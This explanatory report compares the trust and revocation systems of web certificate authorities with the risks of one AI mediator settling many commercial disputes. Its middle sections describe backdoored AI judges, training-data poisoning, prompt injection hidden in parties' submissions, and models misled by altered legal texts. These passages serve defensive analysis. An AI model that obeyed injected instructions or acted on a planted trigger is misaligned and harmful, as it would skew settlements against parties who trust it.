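In 2023, Filippo Valsorda proposed a newer type of log that removes one common cause of failure. It adds a certificate to the tree before replying, instead of replying with a promise to add it within 24 hours. It also stores the tree in plain files instead of a large database, which makes it cheaper to run and easier to copy. Let's Encrypt planned to close its last older logs at the end of February 2026. Chrome used to require at least one promise from an older log. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed dropping that rule, and the current policy no longer contains it.

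### Which browsers enforce logging

All the main desktop browsers now enforce logging. Treitz compared their rules from public documents and tests:

| Browser | Promises required | Log operators accepted | Audits whether logs keep promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2, or 3 if valid for over 180 days | 7 | Yes, for a sample |
| Firefox | 2, or 3 if valid for over 180 days | 7 | No |
| Safari | 2, or 3 if valid for over 180 days | 8 | No |
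| Brave | Follows Chrome's or Apple's policy | 7 or 8 | No information |
| Edge | Enforces logging but publishes no policy | No information | No information |

Firefox was the last to add this protection, in February 2025 on desktop computers. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* (2026) announced it for Android from version 145. But in an unconfirmed report to Mozilla, *CT not enforced if no SCTs is sent*, a user described that version opening a test site that supplied no logging promises.

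Since 15 June 2026, Google Chrome has also required authorities to log every precertificate before they issue the matching certificate. Until then, an authority could issue an unlogged certificate without breaking Chrome's rules, although Chrome itself would reject it. The new rule may help users of software that does not enforce logging, since an honest authority's mistakes should now appear in the logs, but someone with a stolen signing key can ignore it. DigiCert advised customers who wanted to keep their certificates out of the logs to use private authorities, which browsers do not trust by default. For most public websites, publishing a certificate reveals little because every visitor receives it anyway, whereas the parties to a mediated agreement may expect confidentiality.

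The system depends heavily on Google. Chrome's security staff monitor the logs for errors and decide when to retire them, as Acer (2025) describes in *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*. Keeler says that Firefox bases its list of trusted logs on Google's. If Google approved an untrustworthy log by mistake, Firefox would probably accept it too.

Other applications had also been using Google's list, without permission, and could break whenever Google changed it. DeBlasio (2026), in *Upcoming changes for 3p applications relying on Chrome's CT Log Lists*, announced that Google would give them a frozen copy instead. In April 2026 Google added two imitation logs to that copy and published their private keys. This lets website operators keep these applications working after the real logs on the frozen list have closed. But anyone can now sign the required promises without logging a certificate, so the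 check gives these applications little protection against forgery. Chrome itself stops enforcing logging if it has received no new log list for 70 days.

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* is a formal successor to the 2013 design, but Treitz knows of no software that has adopted it.

### Pinning and checks from several locations

With pinning, the method that exposed DigiNotar's false Google certificate, the browser stores which keys or authorities to expect for a site and rejects any others. This blocks a forgery at the first attempt, without anyone having to read a log. However, the browser must already have the right keys. Google could build its own into Chrome, but browser makers could not do this by hand for every website.

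A 2015 standard let websites send pins to visitors' browsers, which enforced them for a period the site chose. Few sites used it, because if a site lost its pinned keys, returning visitors could not connect until the pins expired. The site could not send a correction, because those visitors' browsers refused the connection. An attacker who briefly controlled a site could also pin new keys and demand a ransom for them. Chrome removed the feature in 2019 and Firefox in 2020. Chrome kept its built-in pins for Google's sites, and some mobile apps still pin the servers they use.

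Checking control of a domain from several network locations can stop one kind of false certificate before an authority signs it, whereas pinning and logging deal with certificates that already exist. An attacker may be able to divert the authority's internet traffic, so that when the authority looks for the agreed file on a bank's website, it reaches the attacker's server and finds the file there. Since 2025, industry rules have required authorities to repeat the check from other parts of the internet and to refuse the certificate if too many results disagree. A diversion that works in one region may not work in another, so the attacker usually has to divert traffic from several locations at once. The extra checks would not have stopped DigiNotar's intruder or anyone who had worked out eMudhra's keys, because neither needed an authority's approval.

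## Withdrawing trust from an authority that others depend on

Public logs can expose a false certificate, but browsers will keep accepting it until somebody intervenes. The authority can revoke the certificate, or a root program can distrust the authority. Revocation affects only the certificates that are cancelled, but it works only if the authority is willing to act and knows which ones to cancel. DigiNotar did not know, so browser makers had to distrust it, and browsers then rejected its honest customers' certificates too.

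### How software finds out about a revocation

In the oldest method, an authority signs a certificate revocation list (CRL), which contains the serial numbers of its revoked certificates, and posts it at a web address that appears in each certificate. Software can download the list and look up any certificate it receives. To save time, it may reuse the same copy for days and miss a recent revocation. The authority can also be slow to publish. It has 24 hours to issue a new list after revoking an intermediate certificate. SHECA (2026), a Shanghai authority, missed this deadline and did not notice until 8 February. Long lists also cause problems. Microsoft PKI Services, Microsoft's authority, cited "CRL bloat" while planning a mass revocation in 2025.

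In an online status check, the browser queries the authority about a single certificate, as Iranian users' browsers queried DigiNotar in 2011. The response is usually more current than a stored list, but the query slows the connection and reveals to the authority which site someone is visiting. Some authorities have dropped the service.

Both methods are weak when no answer arrives. If browsers refused to connect without one, an outage at one authority would make all its customers' sites unreachable, so browsers have usually skipped the check and carried on. But an attacker who can divert a victim's connection to a false website can usually also block the victim's query to the authority. The browser then accepts the attacker's revoked certificate and displays the page, so the check does little against the attackers it was meant to stop.

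Browser makers get around this by collecting revocations themselves and sending them to browsers in the background. The browser checks a list on the user's device, so an interceptor has no query to block and would have to cut the victim off from updates beforehand. Firefox blocked eMudhra's intermediates this way in under three hours. Because there is so much revocation data, Chrome has kept its list small by leaving out most ordinary revocations, while Firefox compresses the data to cover far more of them. Most programs other than browsers receive no such list, so eMudhra's keys remained a danger to them.

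### Quick and slow removal

A root program that distrusts a whole authority has to decide how much warning to give. *Final Decision by Google on Symantec* (Markham, 2017) reproduces a March 2017 message about Symantec in which Ryan Sleevi of Google's Chrome team explained the case against sudden removal. Websites have to find another authority without time to compare the alternatives. Until they do, their visitors see a stream of error pages and learn to ignore security warnings. If only one browser acts, people tend to blame the browser. Some sites also serve old devices that recognise only a few long-established authorities.

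When a root program removes an authority slowly, its users go on relying on the authority's checks after the program has decided that it no longer can. They do so even for websites that never dealt with the authority.

Quickly removing a larger authority would break more services, so a large authority can expect more patience and may have less reason to be careful. But even a few certificates can be hard to replace. Nelson and Rowley (2024), in *The Entrust distrust*, describe a 2023 case in which their employer, DigiCert, had to replace 300 faulty certificates at a device manufacturer. The rules allowed five days, but the manufacturer needed a month because faster revocation would have disrupted critical systems and could have endangered consumers.

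Since 2024, Chrome has had a gentler option: it can reject certificates an authority issues after a cut-off date and keep accepting older ones until they expire. An authority could evade the cut-off by writing an earlier date into its certificates, so Chrome uses the timestamps from the public logs. This also stops most new forgeries, since even someone with the authority's key could not get an old timestamp from an honestly run log, but it does not stop forgeries logged before the cut-off.

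### Were large authorities treated more gently?

Symantec is the main test case because it was so large. In January 2015, it had issued more than 30% of all valid certificates. Its share had fallen by 2017, but its certificates still accounted for 42% of the checks that Firefox made. Sleevi warned that the 42% figure overstated the likely disruption because it gave extra weight to busy sites.

The Symantec case began with a public message on 19 January 2017 about questionable certificates. Symantec first put the number at 127, but it grew to at least 30,000, issued over several years. Google found that Symantec had let at least four other organisations issue certificates without proper supervision. According to Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), Symantec had known for some time about security deficiencies at these organisations.

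On 27 July 2017, Google published its final schedule for rejecting Symantec certificates. From 17 April 2018, Chrome would reject those issued before June 2016, and from 23 October 2018, everything from Symantec's old systems. The older certificates went first because Symantec had not been required to log them all, so outsiders knew less about them. Mozilla had wanted to reject the older certificates from 1 December 2017. Google ruled out October 2017 because it gave websites too little time, and December and January because many companies freeze changes to their systems around the end of the year. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* explains that the October 2018 removal started with a small percentage of users and reached everyone over several weeks.

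Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert, which took over issuing certificates to Symantec's customers. Certificates issued from Symantec's old systems after 1 December 2017 were not accepted.

Entrust, one of the oldest certificate authorities, had been in trouble with root programs since 2020 (Ristić, *Entrust in Trouble*, 2024). On 27 June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would reject Entrust certificates issued after the end of October, a cut-off it later moved to 11 November to coincide with a major Chrome release. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of rule violations and broken promises to improve. Nelson and Rowley, who worked for a competitor, add that Entrust had admitted mis-issuing more than 26,000 certificates and had not moved to revoke them. Entrust's chief executive said the events had "no security implications", according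 to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*.

On 30 May 2025 Google announced, on similar grounds, that it would reject certificates issued after 31 July by Chunghwa Telecom, Taiwan's largest telecoms company, and Netlock, a Hungarian supplier of digital signatures and identity services. In *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025), Google told website owners to check whether their certificate named either company or the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet. Some of Chunghwa's customers were therefore probably government bodies, as in the Netherlands in 2011.

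The table counts days from each announcement, using the final schedule for Symantec.

| Authority | Size | Last date for new certificates | Existing certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec | Over 30% of valid certificates in 2015, less by 2017 | After 127 days | Rejected in two groups, after 264 and 453 days |
| Entrust | Much smaller; Google gave no figure | After 137 days | Accepted until they expired |
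| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock | Much smaller; Google gave no figures | After 62 days | Accepted until they expired |

The best evidence that size mattered comes from the Symantec case. Google first proposed to start rejecting Symantec's existing certificates in August 2017, then postponed this until April 2018, citing the scale of Symantec's business as one reason.

Comparing the authorities gives a less clear result. Symantec's old systems had slightly less time to issue new certificates than Entrust did. Symantec's customers also had to replace certificates before they expired, while Entrust's could keep theirs until expiry. Website certificates could last up to 398 days in 2024 and 2025, so Chrome could have kept accepting an Entrust certificate for about 535 days after the announcement, and one from Chunghwa or Netlock for about 460. Both periods are at least as long as the 453 days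 for Symantec. Chunghwa and Netlock got much shorter notice than Symantec or Entrust, which fits the claim about size, but they also came last, so the reason may just be that root programs had become stricter.

Size slowed the action against Symantec, but the record does not show that large authorities were consistently treated more gently. The comparison covers only four authorities, and the tools for withdrawing trust changed between 2017 and 2024. DigiNotar and eMudhra were small and lost browsers' trust within days, but in their cases outsiders had forged certificates or could have done so, which is enough to explain the speed. The comparison also leaves out any authority so large that nobody tried to remove it.

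### Mass revocations without an attack

An authority can cause widespread disruption without losing anyone's trust. If it breaks a rule, it must usually revoke the affected certificates within 24 hours or five days, depending on the violation, even if every certificate names the right owner.

In April 2026 the American authority SSL.com revoked 1.7 million certificates within 24 hours, according to *EJBCA* (Wayne, 2026), a discussion on Mozilla's mailing list. The cause was a fault in EJBCA, certificate software that many authorities use. Keyfactor, which makes EJBCA, explains that in some set-ups the software checked control of a domain only from remote parts of the internet and left out the required check from the authority's own network. SSL.com's *Compliance Update* (2026) reports no sign of a security breach or an incorrect result, and says the problem affected only certificates issued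 through ACME, a system for automatic renewal. By 6 April one other authority, HARICA, had reported the same fault.

HARICA, a Greek authority that supplies universities and research institutes across Europe, had to carry out two mass revocations within a week in July 2026. It had promised in its policy document that from 15 June its website certificates would no longer include the client authentication permission, which lets a server use its certificate to identify itself when it contacts another machine. That had been Chrome's deadline, but in February Chrome postponed it to March 2027. HARICA adjusted its systems to the new date but forgot to change the document (HARICA, 2026). The certificates complied with Chrome's rules but not with HARICA's own, so HARICA had to revoke them within five days.

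An outsider pointed out the discrepancy on 15 July, and HARICA confirmed it three minutes later. HARICA had issued 66,105 affected certificates, and 64,949 were still in use. On 20 July it revoked 63,525 of these in 17 minutes. The rest had already expired or been revoked.

By then Chrome's staff had found another mismatch in the same part of the document. HARICA had removed the address for online status checks from its certificates in March, but its policy still said that every certificate would contain one. This time the mismatch affected about 235,000 certificates, and the deadline was 25 July. CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026) warned customers of the Czech research network that they would have to replace even the certificates that the first incident had just forced them to renew.

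HARICA reported that 71% of the affected domain names had new certificates by the afternoon of 23 July. Many customers had renewed by hand as soon as they got the warning, just as HARICA was preparing to replace certificates automatically. Its servers slowed down, and some customers ended up with duplicates. HARICA could not replace about 1,500 certificates automatically, in some cases because the domain's CAA record did not permit it.

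Customers of SSL.com and HARICA had to replace almost two million certificates in total because of a software fault and two outdated passages in a policy document. Neither authority reported an attack or a stolen key. The total doesn't measure how many websites broke, and automatic renewal probably spared most visitors any interruption.

Some people in the industry think revocation is too harsh a penalty for violations like HARICA's, which endangered nobody. Chrome's staff disagreed in the discussion of the first incident. They called the failures entirely avoidable and said the community should expect "more reliable conformance engineering, not advocacy for weaker obligations". HARICA agreed, and plans to generate its policy text and system settings from a single source. A good reason for strictness is that an authority that could decide which of its own violations mattered would have an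 incentive to find them harmless. But most of the burden of revocation falls on customers who did nothing wrong.

Authorities do not always meet revocation deadlines. In July 2024 DigiCert discovered that it had left out an underscore in one method of checking who controlled a domain. It identified 83,267 affected certificates held by 6,807 customers and planned to start revoking them within 24 hours. Hospitals, telecoms networks and other critical services could not replace theirs in time, and one customer obtained a temporary court order against the revocation. After talks with root programs, DigiCert (2024) extended the deadline to 120 hours. A participant quoted in Bugzilla's *DigiCert* called the court order unprecedented and feared that customers would start seeking such orders en masse. In October 2025 SHECA (2025), a smaller authority, gave itself an extra eight days.

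### Making an authority easier to leave

SSL.com's customers could replace 1.7 million certificates in about a day, while the device manufacturer using DigiCert needed a month for 300. Automation largely explains the difference. With ACME, a program on the web server automatically requests a certificate, proves that it controls the domain, and installs the certificate. A newer extension lets the authority send these programs a renewal schedule, so it can replace certificates before revoking them and spread the work over several days. HARICA relied on this in July, though some programs renewed at once instead of following the schedule.

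Authorities also practise for mass revocations. Mozilla requires them to prepare, and a ballot at the CA/Browser Forum (2025), the industry's standards body, proposed adding such planning to the general rules. In its yearly rehearsal in March 2026, Let's Encrypt (2026) pretended to have missed a rule change, revoked certificates on a test system and told customers' programs to renew.

Shorter certificate lifetimes make it easier to remove an authority by setting a cut-off date, because the certificates it issued before that date expire sooner. According to Unmitigated Risk, the CA/Browser Forum adopted a schedule in April 2025 that reduces the maximum lifetime of a website certificate in steps to 47 days. Suppose an authority's customers renewed on evenly spread dates before the cut-off and keep each certificate until it expires. If certificates last L days, the share of customers still using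 the old authority t days after the cut-off is 1 − t/L.

| Certificates issued | Maximum lifetime | Share still in use 30 days after a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 92% |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 85% |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 70% |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 36% |

Short lifetimes also limit the damage when revocation fails, because a stolen website certificate stops working within weeks. They help much less when an attacker steals an authority's key, because the attacker can sign new certificates until the intermediate certificate expires or software blocks it. eMudhra's weak intermediate certificates were valid until 2040.

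A website can also prepare by arranging a backup authority. Switching is fairly simple because one authority's certificate does the same job as another's. AI mediators may not be interchangeable in this way. The site still has to check that its CAA record permits the backup authority and that its visitors' software trusts that authority. The two authorities should also run different software. A site that used SSL.com and kept HARICA in reserve could have found in April 2026 that both had the EJBCA fault.

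Automation brings its own risk of outages. A site with a 47-day certificate must renew it through its authority at least every seven weeks, compared with about once a year for a 398-day certificate. If the authority's servers or the renewal program fail, the site soon goes down. Many sites use the same few services, so they could go down together. Let's Encrypt recorded a complete outage of its automated service in July 2025 and another outage that December.

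Renewing certificates early gives websites time to cope when an authority fails. Many renewal programs act when about a third of the lifetime remains, which for a 47-day certificate leaves roughly two weeks to repair a fault or switch to another authority. Visitors would not notice an outage of a few hours. Early renewal gives less protection for the six-day certificates that Let's Encrypt made generally available in January 2026, because the same rule leaves only two days. It would give even less if browsers distrusted a very large authority. Let's Encrypt serves almost two thirds of websites, and its customers would all turn to the remaining authorities within weeks. Those authorities might not keep up, since HARICA's servers had trouble replacing 235,000 certificates in four days.

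## How one AI mediator could corrupt many agreements

Suppose 10,000 supplier-buyer pairs use the same AI mediator to settle disputes about late deliveries. Each firm tells the mediator in confidence the worst settlement it would accept. In one dispute, the buyer would accept no less than €40,000 in compensation, and the supplier would pay no more than €60,000. The mediator proposes €50,000, and both firms accept because each does better than its limit.

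Suppose a fault lowers every proposal by €2,000. The buyer accepts an offer of €48,000 because it is still well above its limit. The buyer can't detect the fault because it doesn't know the supplier's limit. If each pair has one such dispute a month, the fault moves €20 million a month from buyers to suppliers, even though both sides would accept every settlement.

The firms and figures are invented, but the worry about relying on one mediator is not new. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) points out that research on cooperation between AI agents often assumes a trusted central mediator, which could in practice exploit what it sees. Its main evidence comes from blockchains, where whoever sets the order of transactions can see other people's pending trades and insert a profitable trade just before or after them. The paper does not discuss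 certificate authorities at this point, and extending the comparison to them is analysis, not documented history, although experiments have tested parts of it.

### A change by someone with access

A language model's output depends on its weights (the billions of numbers set during training) and on its operator's written instructions. An employee or intruder who could edit either could bias every later settlement, exposing all 10,000 pairs at once, much as control of DigiNotar's signing servers exposed every website. The attacker could instead add an instruction that favoured a single supplier, which would affect fewer agreements and be harder to notice.

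In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how far an attacker could bias an AI judge, a language model that grades or ranks other models' answers. They trained a small model to grade answers from 1 to 5 and planted a backdoor in it, a hidden rule that gives a top grade to any answer containing a particular trigger, such as a rare word. An attacker who fully controlled the judge's training and could pass on the altered weights raised their own average grade from 1.5 to 4.9. Tong and colleagues say an attacker could get this much control through internal sabotage or hacking, but consider such cases extreme. Their experiment shows how much damage altered weights can do, but gives little evidence of how often anyone would manage to alter them.

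The operator has access too. Sun and colleagues argue that a mediator could take bribes at no risk if no single participant can prove the cheating. Neither firm in the delivery dispute could prove it, since each knows only one of the two limits. They think a company's wish to protect its reputation may not be enough to deter this, and they cite the antitrust litigation over Google's advertising auctions as a warning.

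### Corrupted training data

An attacker who cannot reach the operator's systems may still be able to influence the text a model learns from, much of which comes from the public web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 malicious documents can compromise a model. The effect was similar in models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The leading models are much larger, and the experiment did not test whether the same number would compromise them.

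Tong and colleagues also tested attackers with less control over an AI judge. An attacker who could only publish good answers containing the trigger, with no control over how those answers were graded in the training data, still raised their own grades by 20%. A single-word trigger in 1% of the training data tripled the attacker's grade. When the researchers poisoned 10% of the data, judges meant to screen out toxic requests let 89% of those requests through. Averaging the judge's weights with those of another model was an easy defence that reduced the attack's success rate to almost zero.

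A backdoor is present in every dispute the model handles, but it acts only when its trigger appears. If the trigger is an odd phrase that only the attacker knows, the backdoor affects the attacker's own disputes and perhaps those of paying customers. If the trigger is common, such as the name of a large shipping company, the backdoor could distort thousands of settlements between firms with no connection to the attacker. Ordinary tests are likely to miss it in either case, because a well-made backdoor doesn't change the model's answers when the trigger is absent.

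### Instructions in a party's submission

A firm can try to influence its own dispute without special access, because the mediator has to read what the firm submits. A language model receives both its operator's instructions and the parties' documents as text, and it may follow an instruction in a document. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the same problem with grant applications, where the applicant controls the document that the AI evaluates and can hide instructions in its formatting or blank spaces.

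*Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (Gudiño, Contet and colleagues, 2025) tests a task close to mediation, in which a language model reads several people's opinions and drafts a statement that reflects the whole group. The researchers took real opinions from a British experiment on 62 policy questions. In each group of three to six opinions, they replaced one with a text designed to steer the result, using up to 80 variants. Three small language models then wrote new statements, and the researchers checked whether these still supported the same side as the original statements.

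The attacks did the most damage when opinions were evenly divided. Texts phrased as orders, or as claims that agreement was impossible, tended to work better than emotional appeals or invented statistics, but the results varied widely. Part of the effect may arise because replacing an opinion also removes a real opinion from the group, which alone could tip the balance when the group is evenly divided. The result is still worrying for AI mediation, because a dispute between two firms is always one against one.

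Defences were only partly effective. A separate program detected 99.3% of the injected texts and wrongly flagged none of the genuine opinions. However, removing the flagged texts and briefly summarising the other opinions gave uneven results until the researchers also retrained the models. The retrained models rarely switched sides when a group leaned clearly one way, but they still tended to give a definite yes or no when a group was evenly divided, sometimes without any attack. A later version of the study, in Gudiño-Rosero's *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), has the more hopeful title "Reasoning Enhances Robustness to Prompt Injection in LLM-Based Consensus".

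Some models are also much easier to manipulate than others. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025), instructions planted in scientific papers clearly shifted the ratings most AI reviewers gave, but had little effect on versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1.

A submission can mislead a model without containing any instruction. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,127 questions about how European Union laws repeal, extend or correct one another. Language models received the relevant legal texts with subtle changes, such as to a date or to the cases a rule covered. The models were free to disregard misleading text, but they tended to trust it over what they had learned in training, and larger models did so more. A supplier could exploit this by citing a delivery rule that no longer applied, and a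 program that looks for hidden instructions would not flag it.

A manipulated submission normally affects one agreement. But a supplier with 500 buyers could reuse the same text in 500 disputes, and other firms could copy it. The manipulation could spread further if the mediator learned from past submissions or carried them over from one dispute to the next, though its designers can avoid both.

A mediator that reads no free text is much harder to manipulate this way. In Ng and Shen's simulated market, the mediator applied a fixed rule to each trade, so the hostile traders tried to manipulate the other traders instead. In the strongest attack, they sent 1,099 private messages meant to spread distrust and 766 trade offers as bait. In the first 50 rounds of the attack, trade between honest traders was 28.5% lower than when the hostile traders simply cheated. But any trade that both sides handed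 to the mediator still went through as agreed. The drawback is that a fixed rule cannot weigh up a complicated dispute.

### A systematic error with no attacker

A mediator can also favour one side without anyone intending it. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies, describes position bias, in which an AI judge's verdict depends on the order in which it reads the answers. If the delivery mediator's software always put the buyer's submission first, even a slight preference for the first submission would favour all 10,000 buyers. Shuffling the order would divide the errors between buyers and suppliers, but the errors would remain in individual settlements.

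An error may also affect only one type of dispute. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) gave language models a case from an earlier experiment with human judges, in which the experimenters had fixed the legally correct outcome. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached it every time, Llama 4 Maverick 75% of the time and GPT-4.1 only half the time. One possible reason is that some models favoured the law of the place where both parties lived, whatever the legal rules required. A mediator with this bias could handle most international disputes well, but it would go wrong whenever two firms from the same country had signed a contract under another country's law.

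These errors affect every agreement of the relevant type, starting on the mediator's first day. There is no intruder or altered file to find, and the operator may believe the system is neutral. The newer models' better scores suggest that some of these errors will disappear as models improve. Others may be hard to detect, because that requires knowing what the mediator should have proposed.

### Where a mediator is more dangerous than an authority

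A certificate makes a narrow claim that somebody can check. A bank knows which keys it uses, so it can recognise a false certificate in a public log. Nobody knows the right compensation for a late delivery with the same certainty. *Judge AI* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in evaluating a language model that applied precedent more accurately than human judges had in the same cases. The researchers could not say whether this made it a better or worse judge, because its decisions resembled those of students, whom few people would consider qualified to be judges.

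*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, says that AI agents currently struggle most in fields where nobody can check the results quickly, such as law, where checking takes a qualified practitioner. A buyer could therefore find its own €48,000 settlement in a public log and still see nothing wrong with it. This would make a log of settlements much less useful than a log of certificates, even if the firms gave up their confidentiality.

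A mediator may also hold far more sensitive information than a certificate authority. A website never has to give the authority its private key, so an intruder there can't steal it. But a mediator can find a good compromise only if it learns things that the parties would hide from each other. In the experiment in Yang and Nyarko's *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), one AI program interviewed a buyer and a seller separately, and another read both interviews before proposing terms.

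The delivery mediator would hold 20,000 confidential limits. Someone who stole them could tell the supplier that the buyer would settle for €40,000, and the supplier could then refuse to pay much more. This could happen in thousands of disputes even if the mediator never made a bad proposal. A firm couldn't make its limit secret again the way a website can replace a stolen key.

Mediators can reduce this danger by asking for secrets only after the parties have agreed on a price. In Yang and Nyarko's experiment, the buyer and seller did this before the interviews began, so a buyer who urgently needed the goods could admit it without giving the seller a reason to charge more. This protection is weaker for firms that deal with each other regularly, because what one side reveals in one dispute may be useful to the other in the next.

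Finally, a bad settlement can do harm sooner than a forged certificate. An attacker with a forged certificate must still intercept a victim's connection, but a bad settlement needs no further attack. If the firms have agreed in advance to accept the mediator's decision, or if a payment system acts on it automatically, the buyer loses its €2,000 as soon as the mediator decides.

### What limits a mediator's power

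In other ways, the mediator is less dangerous than a certificate authority. A certificate authority can endanger websites that never chose it, but the delivery mediator can affect only the 10,000 pairs that use it, unless other software treats its reports as proof of what firms have agreed. A firm that distrusts the mediator can negotiate directly or go to court, although a small supplier may have little choice if its largest customer insists on using it.

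People can also review a proposal before it binds them, whereas a browser accepts a certificate without asking the user. In the experiment by Hale and Gratch, nearly half of the disputes with an AI mediator still broke down, so the mediator didn't control the outcome.

Yang and Nyarko went further and gave each pair a finished agreement to fall back on. Their 344 participants negotiated the sale of a website's domain name in pairs. In half of the experiment, the agreement a pair reached was final, while in the other half the AI proposed a replacement that took effect only if both sides accepted it. Both sides accepted in 65 of 75 pairs, and the other ten pairs kept their original agreement. The AI left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 proposals and mostly added terms about payment and the handover.

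People whose agreements had gone through this process rated their satisfaction at 5.64 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.90 for the others. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that some of the difference may come from the extra attention of an interview, which the comparison group didn't have. Satisfaction ratings also don't measure whether the terms were fair. In the delivery example, a buyer with a limit of €40,000 might be very satisfied with €48,000.

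Review is therefore likely to catch a proposal that is worse than a party's alternative, but it often misses one that merely favours the other side. A buyer would reject €38,000, but the mediator could settle on almost any figure between €40,000 and €60,000. Each firm can check the proposal only against its own limit, and the people who run the mediator may be the only ones who can check it against both limits. Reid and colleagues describe a similar problem with AI agents from different organisations, whose interactions can go wrong in ways that no single organisation's controls can address. Review becomes weaker still if busy firms let software accept every proposal within their limits.

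The parties to a bad settlement can often reopen it. The supplier can pay the missing €2,000 later, with interest, whereas Gmail users in Iran could not undo the interception of their messages. When the harm is purely financial, being able to repair it later is probably the mediator's greatest advantage over a certificate authority, but someone must first find out which settlements were bad.

### Doubt about past agreements

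Suppose the operator of the delivery mediator discovers a backdoor that has been active for six months, during which the mediator settled 60,000 disputes. Even if the backdoor affected only 1% of them, nobody knows at first which 600, so all 60,000 agreements are in doubt. The Dutch authorities faced a similar problem with DigiNotar. Its records were incomplete, so they had to treat genuine certificates as suspect along with the false ones.

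The number of agreements that need review depends on the kind of fault. If an intruder changed the mediator's instructions, dated copies of each version would show when the change was made, provided the intruder could not alter the copies. If a firm put instructions to the mediator in its submissions, investigators could search for that text and might need to review only a few disputes. But corrupted training data or a systematic error would cast doubt on every agreement that model mediated.

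It may be easy to prove that a fault existed and still be impossible to say what it did to a particular agreement. Suppose that sound proposals centre on the midpoint between the two limits but vary with the facts of each dispute, with a standard deviation of €5,000. (The standard deviation measures how widely the proposals typically spread.) A proposal €2,000 below the midpoint is then quite ordinary. But if the disputes are independent, the average of 10,000 proposals varies far less, with a standard deviation of

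€5,000 / √10,000 = €50.

If the average proposal for a whole month is €2,000 below the midpoint, the gap is 40 times the expected variation, too large for chance to plausibly explain. An investigator who knew both firms' limits in every dispute could be sure that the mediator had favoured suppliers, but still couldn't tell one buyer whether its €48,000 resulted from the fault or from a weak case.

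If a repaired mediator reran an old dispute and gave €51,000 instead of €48,000, that would not prove the original figure was a mistake, because language models can give different answers to the same question even when nothing is wrong with them. Running each dispute many times would give a more reliable average, but the firms might still disagree about whether the repaired mediator was right.

Correcting the agreements is harder than replacing certificates. A new certificate does the same job as the old one, and a web server can often request and install it automatically. Reopening a settlement takes money from a supplier that may have done nothing wrong and may already have spent it. Some firms will have closed, and others will have signed new contracts that relied on the old settlement.

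If the fault moved every proposal by about the same amount, the operator could avoid 60,000 separate inquiries by paying each buyer €2,000 from an insurance fund. Equal payments would not work for a backdoor that took €15,000 from each of 600 buyers, because those buyers would recover only a small part of their losses and most of the money would go to firms that had lost nothing.

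## How correlated failure changes the risk across many agreements

Whether an insurance fund could cover the losses from a faulty mediator depends on how many agreements fail in the same year. Suppose each of the 10,000 supplier-buyer pairs from the earlier example has one agreement, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given year because its mediator is compromised or faulty. On average, ten agreements fail a year, whether each pair has its own mediator or all the pairs share one.

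With 10,000 independent mediators, the number of failures each year stays close to ten, and the chance of more than 30 in a year is less than one in ten million. With one shared mediator, no agreements fail in 999 years out of 1,000, and all 10,000 fail together in the remaining year.

A firm that compared track records would probably prefer the shared mediator, because it has a 90% chance of going a century without a failure, while the independent mediators together produce about ten failures every year.

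### The variance formula

The spread in the number of failures can be calculated from its variance, the square of the standard deviation. Let N be the number of agreements, p the chance that any one fails, and ρ the correlation between the failures of any two. The correlation is 0 if failures are unrelated and 1 if the agreements always fail together.

Each agreement adds p(1 − p) to the variance. Each agreement also forms a pair with each of the N − 1 others, and every such pairing adds ρp(1 − p). The total is

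Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)ρp(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

The expected number of failures is Np, which doesn't depend on ρ at all. For N = 10,000 and p = 0.001, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation ρ | Expected failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 316 |

A correlation of 0.01 looks negligible, but it makes the standard deviation ten times as large, because the formula multiplies ρ by 9,999.

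Adding more agreements does not dilute the risk, because as N grows, the standard deviation of the share that fails approaches √(ρp(1 − p)) rather than zero. With ρ = 0.1, that is 1%, ten times the average share. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes the same argument about AI agents in finance. Losses across many independent risks settle near their average, but one bad update or attack can affect every agent that runs on the same model.

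### One mediator, ten separate ones or ten overlapping ones

Suppose there are ten independent mediators, between the extremes of one and 10,000, each with the same 0.1% yearly chance of failure. The risk depends on how many agreements each mediator can affect. Each could handle a separate set of 1,000 agreements, or any of the ten could bind any of the 10,000 pairs.

| Arrangement | Chance that any mediator fails in a year | Agreements exposed if one fails | Expected number exposed per year | Standard deviation |
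|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mediator for all | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 | 316 |
| Ten separate mediators | 1.0% | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Ten overlapping mediators | 1.0% | 10,000 | about 100 | about 990 |

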